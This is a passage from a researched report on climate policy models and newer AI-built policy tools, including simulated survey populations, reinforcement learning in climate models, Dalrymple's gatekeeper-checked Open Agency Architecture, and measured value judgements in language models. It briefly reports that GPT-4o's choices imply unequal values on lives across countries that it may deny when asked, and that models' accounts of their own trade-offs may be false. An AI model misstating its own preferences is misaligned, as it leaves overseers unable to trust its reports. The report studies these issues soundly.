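The critics had written to *Nature* long before most users of the study heard of the problem. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a persistent critic of climate research, gives the dates in *Too Big to Fail*. Schötz submitted his critique on 8 May 2024, three weeks after the study appeared, and Hsiang's team submitted theirs on 16 September. *Nature* put a warning on the study on 6 November 2024 but did not publish the critiques until August 2025.

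Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* and the network's own overview both date the NGFS scenarios to 5 November, the day before the warning. Pielke gives 8 November, which would mean that the network ignored a warning that had already been published. The delay afterwards is easier to criticise. The NGFS told users about the critiques in a notice updated on 22 August 2025, more than nine months after the warning. It said that the revision had "limited impacts on results", although nobody had yet peer-reviewed the revision and Hsiang's team had reported that projected damage fell by two-thirds when Uzbekistan was excluded.

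On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account when interpreting the fifth set of scenarios. The network promised to publish its next long-term scenarios, with an updated method, by the end of 2026 and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them. Its publication list from April to late October 2026 includes no new long-term scenarios.

Many results in the fifth set, such as the cost of switching to clean energy, don't use the faulty damage function, so Pielke went too far when he argued in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that users should ignore the whole set. The results that do use it include all the economic model's estimates of physical damage and of combined physical and transition costs. A bank can't correct these by subtracting a few percentage points, because the error also affects how losses differ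 between regions and grow over time.

The retraction also doesn't show that climate damage is small. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports losses of a similar size from the institute's own work with different data. Carbon Tracker had criticised the fifth set as too optimistic, because it still assumed strong economic growth in a much hotter world.

### Who chose, who could see and how long correction took

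| | Who picked the number | Who could see the assumption | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in temperature pathways | Governments chose the limit, and modellers chose most of the settings | Specialists who read the model documentation | Still in dispute almost 20 years after the choice of RCP2.6 |
| US carbon price | Officials, under instructions from the president | Anyone who read the official reports | Months for a change of policy, almost seven years for the scientific overhaul |
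| NGFS damage estimate | A network of central banks, using one study | Anyone able to run the public data and code | 13 months from adoption to retraction, and about two years to a promised replacement |

The American assumptions were the easiest to see, which made them easy to fight over. A new president could change the price by changing whose harm counts, without disputing any climate science. The reversals of 2017 and 2021 came from different value judgements, not scientific corrections, and voters could at least tell who had made each judgement.

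Nobody was comparably responsible for how much carbon removal the temperature pathways included. Modellers could point to the governments that chose the temperature limit, and governments could point to the IPCC. The assumption of carbon removal also spread through thousands of later studies, so a single retraction or presidential order could not undo it.

The mistake in the NGFS case was plain and should have been the simplest kind to fix. Hopper estimated that anyone with the code could have confirmed the Uzbekistan problem in about a day. But Hsiang's team waited almost 11 months for *Nature* to publish its critique, while the central banks' scenarios included the faulty estimate without a notice to users.

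## AI-built models in use and proposed for public decisions

AI-built policy models have had far less influence than the NGFS scenarios or the US carbon price. The best-documented case of one changing official procedures concerns the evacuation of a university stadium. Companies now sell simulated populations, mostly to other companies. Shared world models come closest to IAMs in ambition, but they are still largely plans.

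### How to build a simulated population

A population simulation starts with personas, which are short descriptions of the people in it. Personas written from census tables may have traits that don't fit together. *How a simulation works*, by Aaru, a start-up that sells such simulations, points out that a simulated population can match every official total for age and occupation and still fill classrooms with retirees. Aaru says it learns which traits occur together from public records and licensed data, such as anonymised card payments, and then samples complete profiles from those patterns.

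Other builders start from real individuals. They interview someone at length, and when a client asks a new question, a language model uses the relevant parts of the interview to predict how that person would answer. Builders often call the simulated person a digital twin.

A simulated survey does little more than have each agent, or simulated person, answer alone and then count the answers as a pollster would. A poll of 400,000 randomly chosen people would have a sampling error below 0.2 percentage points, but a run with 400,000 agents is less precise because the agents depend on the same model and share its mistakes.

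Simulated people can also influence each other. The stadium simulation in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* works in rounds. In each round, a program gives the language model a description of every undecided person's situation: where they are, who is nearby, how far away the exits are and what their friends or relatives have written in a group chat. For each person, the model returns a destination from a list of twelve, a message to the group and whether the person has decided. People then move towards their destinations, more slowly where the crowd is dense. The main result is how long it takes 80 per cent of the crowd to get out.

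The designers also set many things by hand. Fifty coordinators stand around the stadium, each recommending one exit. When someone heading for a different exit comes near a coordinator, there is a 50 per cent chance that the person's whole group stops to reconsider. The designers chose that probability, much as modellers choose the growth limits in an IAM, and the language model does not affect it.

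### The emergency planning study

Yuxuan Li, Sauvik Das and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University built the simulation with a university emergency team between May 2024 and August 2025. They worked mainly with five officials. In their first version, 100 simulated students received a lockdown announcement and spread messages about it, and each message reached a random 70 per cent of the group. The officials worried about misinformation but doubted the tool would help. One pointed out that the important conversations might happen in private channels, where nobody could compare them with the simulation.

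The researchers therefore switched to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and can be observed. The next version put 500 students in a simplified stadium. One official immediately asked about people with disabilities, and the model also lacked the aisles, the volunteers and the real wording of announcements. A third version added these and had 3,000 agents. In this version, jams formed well short of the exits, as students heading for distant exits collided on the way. The officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

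In May 2025 the researchers watched the real event. More than half of those present were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating, where students went to find them. The simulation had left families out. The final version included them, which brought it to about 13,000 agents. The officials were willing to use it for emergencies they had never seen only after they judged that its routine departures matched what they saw every year.

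The officials' first idea, moving the coordinators, made little difference in the simulation. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the simulated time to evacuate 80 per cent of people by 23 per cent. The team sent that idea to a formal feasibility review and immediately adopted two others: training coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and writing separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

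This is real influence on a small scale. One official insisted that only the process had changed and that the policy was still to protect life and property. Nobody has tried the new procedures in an emergency, when frightened people may behave differently. The result for coordinators may also depend on the 50 per cent setting, because their positions would probably matter more if people always obeyed them.

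Li, Das and Shirado think the approach suits problems with a routine version that officials can observe, such as hospital demand or disruption to public transport. They say long-term climate adaptation often lacks one. Climate modellers have always had this problem, and putting a language model into the simulation does not solve it.

### Simile, Gallup and Aaru

The commercial market is growing much faster than this kind of slow joint work. Joon Sung Park launched Simile in 2025 while finishing his doctorate at Stanford University. The company built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to study questions such as why patients don't take their medicine.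 In its own paper on the project, CVS Health says its leaders can also forecast how colleagues, analysts and competitors will behave.

Simile charges more for larger panels. In July 2026 it announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion. It says its accuracy is 85 to 99 per cent, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. Simile's *The Simulation Company* says that leading companies use the product to "test policy changes", which may refer to company policies, such as rules on refunds or remote work, rather than public policy.

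Gallup, the American polling company, is more careful. Starting in autumn 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 members of its US panel in depth, and it works with Simile to turn the interviews into "agent banks", collections of agents that each cover a topic. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion. They think simulated answers could help test survey questions before real people answer them. In early tests, the simulated answers came close enough to human ones to justify more work, particularly on subjects similar to those of the interviews.

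Gallup describes its checks on Simile's method as independent, but it is Simile's partner, and Simile's website advertises a waiting list for a joint offering. If Gallup publishes full results, including the failures, outsiders can judge how much the partnership matters.

Aaru, which three teenagers founded in 2024, trains its agents mainly on what people do, such as what they buy, because people often misreport their own behaviour. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* that its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the consulting firm EY. EY spent six months surveying 3,600 wealthy people, and Aaru simulated the same survey in a day. In the real survey, 82 per cent said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Ned Koh, one of the founders, said that the true figure is 20 to 30 per cent and that Aaru's simulation gave about 40.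 The simulation did well on this question, but it is only one question, and the seller picked it. Koh did not disclose the system's architecture to Roytburg.

### What governments have done so far

Singapore has the clearest case of government use. Its technology agency, GovTech Singapore, built a persona tool called Echo, which officials use to check draft messages. The agency illustrates the need with a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021 that showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while a man relaxed on a sofa. The public took it as a message about gender roles. A tool that catches such mistakes would be useful, but it tests how a government explains a policy it has already chosen.

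The other evidence is weaker. EY, Aaru's partner, says that Heartland Forward, an American policy organisation, used Aaru to estimate attitudes to AI in 20 states. In Britain, Government Transformation's *Permission to go* profiles Ben Warner, founder of Electric Twin, and describes how the company's simulated audiences would change policy-making if the government adopted them, but does not report that the government has done so.

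Steerpike, a political diary column in The Spectator, reports that officials from three British departments, including the Home Office, signed up for software from Nostrada.ai. The software uses ministers' speeches, posts and press quotes to imitate them individually, so that officials can try out a proposal before taking it to the real minister. A diary item is weak evidence, and signing up doesn't show that anyone changed a proposal because of the software. The imitations may also be inaccurate. Aaru tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell and found that it could not predict them accurately, even with decades of their public statements. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out when simulating a large population, but not when simulating one minister.

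### Software that searches for climate policies

Researchers have also added AI to IAMs. For example, work on climate equity pairs an IAM with reinforcement learning. The agent starts without the model's equations and learns from the scores its actions receive.

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, used a model with only three variables, which are excess carbon in the air (A), economic output (Y) and knowledge of renewable energy (S). In this model:

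growth rate of Y = β − θA

The constant β is the growth rate without climate damage, and θ is how much each unit of carbon reduces that rate. Growth therefore stops when the amount of carbon, A, reaches β/θ. Renewable energy displaces fossil fuels as S increases. The simulation can end either in stagnation with high carbon or in lasting growth on renewable energy.

At each step the agent could do nothing, halve the relative cost of renewables, halve β, or do both. Wolf and colleagues tried three scoring rules. The first rewarded the agent for staying far from dangerous limits, such as too much carbon or too little output. The second used the same score but halved it if the agent took one measure and quartered it if the agent took both. The third gave one point for reaching the good outcome, subtracted one for crossing a limit, and gave no other feedback.

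Successful agents usually began by using both measures at once. When intervention carried a penalty, they still acted early but then did nothing as often as possible. The third rule led to success less consistently than the first. From some starting points the agents seemed bound to fail, because a growing economy with too little knowledge of renewables burned fossil fuels until it crossed the carbon limit.

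The agents often chose slower growth, which the IPCC's storylines leave out. They could choose it because the researchers had made it one of the four actions. As with the degrowth pathways, the model is too small to show the social costs of that choice. Wolf and colleagues call the implications modest and see the method mainly as a way to explore and debug IAMs. That use is sensible because software that searches for high scores is likely to find places where a model's equations give absurd results.

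Real climate policy involves many governments with different interests, so Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, propose giving each region its own agent. Researchers would use one version to study how the regions cooperate or compete. In another, some agents would learn to imitate governments' past behaviour, and one more would learn the best response to them.

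They acknowledge the obstacles. One large economic model has 4,000 variables, compared with three in the earlier experiment, and a trained agent often can't explain its choices. They mainly warn that a better search can't make up for a poor model. If software searched for the best path in the 2008 version of DICE, where 6 °C of warming costs only 8 per cent of output, it would use that figure whether or not it was right.

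### A foundation model for climate research

*Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research* (Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger system, a foundation model that would link climate physics, the effects of warming and society's responses. A foundation model is a general AI system trained on varied data and then used for many tasks. Specialised modules would handle different kinds of data, and some could contain simplified physical equations. A ministry could ask how extreme heat would affect electricity demand, and researchers could study heat and water shortages by reusing what the system had learned.

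The team includes experienced IAM researchers and wants to extend IAMs and climate models rather than replace them. It calls the project a grand challenge for the next decade. One problem is that a system learns by comparing its answers with correct ones, and nobody has correct answers for policies that no government has tried.

Existing model runs could fill part of that gap, and the plan's inputs include simulations of climate, energy and the economy. But a system trained on IAM scenarios would probably also learn their common patterns, such as steady growth and heavy use of carbon removal. A critic could not simply change the discount rate behind those scenarios, because its effects would be spread across millions or billions of learned parameters.

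### The IPCC and generative AI

AI could also change the assessments that gave IAMs much of their authority. The IPCC's sixth assessment took more than 700 selected authors several years and runs to about 8,000 pages, so AI tools that search and summarise research are appealing. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, describes four situations the IPCC might face by 2030, as thought experiments rather than predictions.

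| Scenario | Trust in AI | Who does the work | Main difficulty for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | Mostly AI | Authors become checkers, and many readers rely on AI summaries |
| Superior truth machine | High | People using AI | Other groups publish "shadow" assessments of the same research |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | People using AI | Authors struggle to keep up, and limits on AI may put poorer countries at a disadvantage |
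| Public backlash | Low | Mostly AI | Critics use any sign of AI to discredit the report |

The IPCC's job is partly political, because governments approve its summaries and then usually accept them as common ground in climate negotiations. A faster AI summary might be as accurate, but no government would have approved it. Two officials who asked a chatbot about melting permafrost could also get slightly different answers. Developers can make the answers more consistent, but as Buck and colleagues point out, a consistent system can keep repeating the same misreading.

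They suggest that the IPCC could prepare its key statements for use in AI systems, license tools based on its reports, or offer an official chatbot. Governments would have to agree unanimously on any comprehensive AI policy. Readers are already putting IPCC text through chatbots, so unofficial use will continue whatever the governments decide.

### Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

The IPCC gives governments a shared account of the climate and leaves the decisions to them. David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture would go further and use a shared model to find and check plans.

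In his design, specialists would work with AI to write linked models of the parts of the world that matter to a decision. Where they could not settle on one probability, the model would include a range of probabilities. Other people would review the models before anyone used them. Separately, the people affected would state which futures they wanted and which they wanted to rule out, and a bargaining step would search for a compromise among those people.

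AI would search for a plan only after that. A separate program would try to prove that, according to the model, the plan kept the risk of breaking the agreed limits below a set level. People would carry out the plan only if the proof succeeded, and would keep comparing the model with events.

This order of steps is attractive because people could argue about their goals without also arguing about the science. The proof could also expose a plan that scores well by doing something dangerous. But the proof holds only if the model is right. Economists can't choose between damage curves that give losses of 8 and 50 per cent at 6 °C, so a shared model that reflected this uncertainty would have to include both. The checker might then be unable to approve any plan that risked much warming, or might approve only plans that cost far too much.

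ARIA funded public research on the central idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple in charge. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a model of the world and a written safety requirement to check an AI system's proposed actions. Such checks are easier for an electricity grid than for a society, because engineers know the equations that govern a grid and can say what counts as a failure.

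The mathematical tools the programme now focuses on may prove useful for a shared world model, but ARIA is not running such a model for public decisions, and nobody has built the full Open Agency Architecture.

### The Gaia Network and rival models

The Gaia Network's designers see it as a gradual route towards Dalrymple's goal. A farmer, an insurer and a water authority could each publish a model and use the others' results, without everyone first having to agree on one reviewed model. Users would adjust their trust in rival models as predictions came true or failed.

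That could work through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. Suppose users start with equal trust in two models of a wheat field. The first gave the actual harvest a 30 per cent chance and the second gave it 10 per cent. Trust in the first rises from 50 to 75 per cent, since 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. It would rise further if the first model also gave the next harvest a higher chance than the second did.

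This shows disagreement that a single model might hide. It works best where results arrive often, as harvests do, so farming was a good subject for the network's pilot. Two models of the economy in 2100, by contrast, could make the same predictions for decades before events showed which was more accurate.

### How these tools spread, compared with IAMs

| AI-built model | What exists at the end of 2026 | Known effect on public decisions |
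|---|---|---|
| Stadium simulation | A working system at one university | Two changes to procedures, with a new exit under review |
| Simile and Aaru | Commercial products | No confirmed choice of government policy |
| Echo | A government tool in Singapore | Helps officials check messages |
| Reinforcement learning in IAMs | Experiments, mostly with small models | None reported |
| Climate foundation model | A proposal | None |
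| Open Agency Architecture | A plan, with related research at ARIA | None |
| Gaia Network | A proposal and a partial pilot | None reported |

The stadium model came into use much as RAINS did. Officials compared it with something they knew, asked for corrections and then used it for decisions within their power. This took 16 months for one building, and few ministries would spend that long on every question.

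Simile and Aaru are spreading through sales, whereas IAM teams needed public money and a place in the IPCC's process. Simile reached its $2 billion valuation about a year after its launch. IAM teams shared their results in a common database, but a company that buys a simulated survey has no reason to share it with competitors, so a large market could develop without producing any public body of results.

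A government could move from testing messages to testing policies without formally deciding to. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that simulated consultation could gradually displace real consultation, especially when budgets are tight. Supporters can fairly answer that many decisions get no consultation, and that a rough simulation might be better than an official's guess.

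But the simulations need real surveys. Gallup plans to measure how quickly its agents become less accurate as the world changes. If ministries paid for simulations by cutting their surveys, they would lose the data they needed to update the agents and to notice when the agents were wrong.

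## Where value judgements enter AI-built models

New surveys can correct a simulated population on facts, such as how many people drive to work, but they can't settle what the simulation should measure or whose interests should count most. Climate economists settle one such question when they set a discount rate. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that they could in principle ask the public, but in practice choose the rate themselves. They do record the rate they choose. Value judgements can enter an AI-built policy model at six points, from the wording of the question to the rule for aggregating across people, and at several of these points nobody records the judgement.

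### The question and its categories

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide up the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model answered six times per country, giving 48 budgets. On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3 per cent of the money in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, compared with a real share of 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing about four times its real share. Only Claude's budgets changed much from one country to the other.

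Some of the gap probably comes from how the question was framed. The prompt listed twelve areas of spending, including education, justice and the environment, while real social budgets, according to the paper, go almost entirely on pensions, health and a few kinds of benefit. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent in Spain, close to the 8.3 per cent each area would get from an even split. The models also started from a total and a list of problems, whereas a finance minister starts from pensions already promised.

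This choice is written down in the prompt, so a critic who has the prompt can change the list of areas and run the test again.

### Training data and later training

No document sets out the values in a model's training data. Language models learn from text, and far more of it comes from some countries than from others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models came closest to public opinion in English- and Spanish-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and were further from it in countries such as Myanmar and Egypt. Asking the questions in a country's own language moved the answers closer to local opinion in over 82 per cent of 240 tests. A team that simulates Egyptians in English may therefore shift the results without discussing the choice of language.

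Fiction may also influence the value judgements AI models make. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. One question it puts to the models is whether future people matter as much as people alive now, the judgement that ρ represents in DICE.

After this first stage, developers train the model to give answers that score well. A second program, called a reward model, often does the scoring. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over others. A developer's choice of reward model therefore partly determines whose opinions are rewarded.

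*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compared policy recommendations for the United States from chat models and from base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chat models. Both leaned left, but the base models leaned less, so the lean seems to begin in the training data and grow during the later training. However, another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the recommendations as left or right, and its own leaning could have affected the labels.

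Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, used a conjoint experiment, in which a model judges invented policies with varying effects. From enough of these judgements, a researcher can work out how much weight the model gives each effect. The models again leaned left. They gave inflation more weight when judging monetary policy and public debt more weight when judging taxes. This method comes close to recovering the weights in a welfare formula, even though the models have no such formula to read.

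### What a developer's rulebook discloses

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The new version lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

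OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reasonable position for an assistant that can ask its user what to do. But a model that has to fill in a budget or answer for a simulated pensioner must choose something, and where its instructions don't cover the choice, the value judgement comes from its training.

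The Model Spec is only a partial disclosure because it describes what OpenAI is aiming for, whereas the 0.985 in DICE determines what the software does. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is asking the public where they disagree with it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A policy model needs guidance on those cases. For example, a rule to act with care doesn't tell a council how many minutes of commuting time equal one hospital visit. A simulation may also run on a model released before the Spec was revised, as the stadium simulation did with GPT-4.1.

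### Trading lives against lives and money

Researchers have tried to infer the missing exchange rates from what models choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a score to each outcome. For saving N lives in a given country, the score was:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The values of a and b differ by country. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. Because the score depends on the logarithm of the number of people saved, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 raises it by the same amount as saving two people instead of one.

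These rates are much less stable than a parameter in an equation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put such choices to five models, either without context or within the task of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, with saving lives above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. In a related test on rankings of countries, changing the task had far more effect than rewording the question. A ministry that checks a model by asking it questions without context may therefore get different trade-offs when the same model drafts its report.

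*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that AI models also disagree with people on real dilemmas. In controversial cases, they often chose a different transplant recipient from the human majority. Unlike people, for example, they often would not weigh a patient's serious crimes against having children to support.

A model's stated choices may not reveal what guides its behaviour elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models didn't produce better work when the reward for doing so was saving 1,000 lives.

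### Are language models patient?

Direct tests of discounting mostly use small sums of money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. It summarises the answers with a single number, k, where $100 received after d days is worth $100 ÷ (1 + kd) today. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. By this measure, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today to the models and about $43 to the people.

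Two years earlier, *LLM economicus?* (2024) found the reverse, with every model discounting more steeply than humans. But it used delays of up to 50 years, so the newer models may seem more patient only because they were tested on shorter delays.

Neither result provides a discount rate for climate policy. The questionnaire covered delays far shorter than a century, and its questions were about a person's own money, not future generations. If someone extended the formula to a century with a k of 0.0016, a $1 million loss would be worth about $17,000 today, less than at a constant 4 per cent. The "patient" models would then discount the loss roughly as Nordhaus does.

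A more useful test would be whether a model can apply a discount rate that someone else has chosen. *EconEvals* (2025) tests this by stating the user's interest rate in the prompt and requiring the model to choose accordingly. Vaguer instructions are risky because they can have the opposite of the intended effect. When *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) prompted models to focus on the future, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok-3 Mini adjusted strongly, but some others, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more than before.

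Little research has examined the climate advice that AI models give. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examines whether ChatGPT tailors its answers to the politics it infers from a user's views on subjects such as abortion and gun rights. It does not address what carbon price a model would recommend.

### Simulated people who are too alike

The builder of a population simulation also chooses which traits describe each person, such as age, income and party. The written description does not show which traits the builder left out. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that people who test these simulations treat each simulated respondent as a random draw from everyone who fits the description. Real people who fit the same description disagree with each other, and the same person can answer differently on another day. A language model, however,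 tends to give the answer the description suggests.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans' answers with those of real Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23 to 24 per cent of that of the real ones. On homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans, it was 66 to 70 per cent.

Suppose real opinions of a new road charge average 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a fifth of people score it below 4. In a simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6, almost nobody does. The simulation misses the strong opponents, who may have the most to lose. Pew found that simulations also exaggerate differences between groups, which can make each group look like a stereotype.

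Simulations do better at predicting average effects. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes a project that used GPT-4 to predict how Americans would respond to 476 treatments from earlier experiments, such as reading a text or watching a video. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. Such predictions would help an official choose between two leaflets, but not work out who will object. Even the averages can be wrong. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found simulated people more averse to risk than real ones, and warned that this could lead to overly cautious policies.

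*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that long interviews and training on survey data both reduce the flattening. It also cites a result in which a statistical formula with no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

### Which result to report

The stadium team's main measure, the time for 80 per cent of the crowd to get out, leaves out the last 2,600 people, who probably include many of those with disabilities. A change that got most people out faster but left the slowest inside for longer would count as an improvement. The 80 per cent threshold is at least in writing, so anyone who objects to it can ask how long the whole crowd takes to get out.

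Simulated surveys involve a less visible choice. A researcher can ask the model what percentage of a group would give each answer, or read the probabilities the model assigns to the answers internally. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the two methods can produce different most popular answers for the same group and question. Question format matters too. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) notes that real people endorse more items when they must answer yes or no to each than when they tick all that apply. A client who sees only the final percentages can't tell which method or format produced them.

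### Adding people up

A simulated poll usually counts each agent once. Shared world models need a more complex rule because they would help choose between plans that suit different groups. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe a "bargaining solver" for Dalrymple's architecture. The solver would pick one plan based on the value of each plan to each party.

Suppose plan A gives one group a gain of 10 and another a gain of 1, while plan B gives them gains of 5 and 4. Adding the gains favours A, 11 to 9. The Nash product multiplies them and favours B, 20 to 10, because a very small gain for any group makes the whole product small.

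| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 9 | A |
| Sum, with the second group's scores doubled | 12 | 13 | B |
| Nash product | 10 | 20 | B |
| Nash product, if the first group could get 4 without a deal | 6 | 4 | A |
| Nash product, with three seats for the first group | 1,000 | 500 | A |
| Nash product, with future people scoring A at 6 and B at 2 | 60 | 40 | A |

The sum works only if a point means the same to both groups. Doubling one group's scores, which might be no more than a change of scale, reverses the result. The product avoids this problem because doubling those scores would double both products. But it counts only what each group gains compared with having no deal. If the first group could get 4 without a deal, its gains shrink to 6 under A and 1 under B, and A wins. A rich country that can afford its own sea walls would have such a strong fallback,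 so the rule can favour those who need a deal least.

Kolly and Segerie also ask who the parties would be, and suggest countries, religions, companies, generations and people from the future. The product depends on the answer. If three members of the first group each had a seat, A would win by 1,000 to 500, although nobody's situation had changed.

Future people can't attend, so somebody has to score the plans for them. In the last row of the table, their representative's guess decides the outcome. Designers could also give future people less weight, for example by using the square root of their scores. B would then win by about 28 to 24. That weighting would work much like a discount rate, and economists and philosophers would argue about it in the same way. Weighting present groups raises the same problem as Negishi weights, because the weights can cancel the extra value of a gain to the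 poor.

All of this would at least be written down. Dalrymple's plan includes software that tracks changes to the stated preferences, so a critic could find the rule and the list of parties. In this respect, the most ambitious kind of AI-built model would be easier to inspect than a simulated poll.

### Can questioning the model replace reading it?

Value judgements may be harder to find in a language model than in equations, because a language model has no discount factor to look up and its account of its own trade-offs may be false. But equations can hide value judgements too, as the little-known Negishi weights show.

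Defenders of AI can reply that anyone with access can question a language model thousands of times at little cost. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) did this with the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. An earlier study had used a single wording. Across many wordings that described the scenario, reasoning models chose to push in 43 to 71 per cent of answers and other models never did. The original wording had shown a difference about a tenth as large. The paper calls single-prompt tests unreliable and recommends using many wordings and collecting 100 answers to each, which it says costs very little.

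Developers can also change a model's leanings. In *Utility Engineering*, researchers retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias fell visibly. But the simulated citizens were built from census profiles, and their opinions may have been less varied than real people's, as in other simulated populations. A real assembly would be a better target, and its members could publish their reasons.

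The reply is right about cost, but questioning a model only shows its range of behaviour in the situations somebody thought to test. That range can shift when the task changes, and it doesn't include a number that anyone can edit. A ministry can deal with this fairly well by repeating its actual policy question with different wordings, personas and models, and publishing how far the answers move, but only if it runs the model itself rather than buying just the final percentages from a vendor.

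## What disclosure did and did not achieve

In disputes about climate models, people have used "transparency" to mean at least five things, and each lets an outsider do something different. For example, a ministry that runs a model itself can learn things about it that a written description leaves out.

| Level | What outsiders get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the model's parts and equations | Learn what the model includes and leaves out |
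| Input data | The figures the modellers entered | Question a particular cost, limit or growth rate |
| Code | The program itself | Check that it does what the description promises |
| Rerunning | Program, data and enough guidance to use them | Change a figure and see what happens |
| Understanding | An account of which assumptions produced a result | Judge how far to rely on it |

A modeller can provide some of these without the others. Code without input data shows how the software selects the cheapest power station, but not what price it used for a wind farm. An outsider can also run a model repeatedly without working out why its results keep including nuclear power.

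### Keepin's hand calculator

IIASA's energy study took more than seven years and over 225 person-years. It produced two scenarios for world energy up to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. The modellers used a linked set of computer models, in which MESSAGE calculated the cheapest mix of fuels and power stations. Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models, and the original plan was for him to simplify them, according to Wynne's *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983).

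Keepin's position gave him unusual access. He could use IIASA's 570-page volume on the models and their data, which an earlier critic had not been able to use, and he could read the computer input files and the printouts of the final results. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) treated the models as a black box. He tried to predict their results from their inputs with a hand calculator, without rerunning the models, and compared his predictions with the printouts.

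Coal was the simplest case. The modellers had entered a ceiling on yearly coal mining in the high-growth scenario for a region that included Western Europe, Japan and Australia. The ceiling was 550 gigawatt-years in 1980 and rose in steps to 1,000 in 2015, where it stayed. The eleven figures in the printout for coal mining were the same as the eleven entered for the ceiling.

For electricity, Keepin took the study's demand estimate and ranked the power sources by cost. He used as much of the cheapest source as the input limits allowed, then did the same with the next cheapest, until he had met the demand. His curves matched the published scenario up to 2010 and stayed close to it afterwards.

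When software ranks sources by cost, a very small difference can decide the outcome. In this region, conventional nuclear power cost $136 per kilowatt-year and power from fast-breeder reactors $143. In 2005 the assumed supply of cheap uranium ran out, which raised the cost of conventional nuclear power by $10 to $146. Breeders were now 2 per cent cheaper, so the software built them as fast as the limits allowed. The breeder's own cost did not change in these figures, although later accounts mention a sharp drop.

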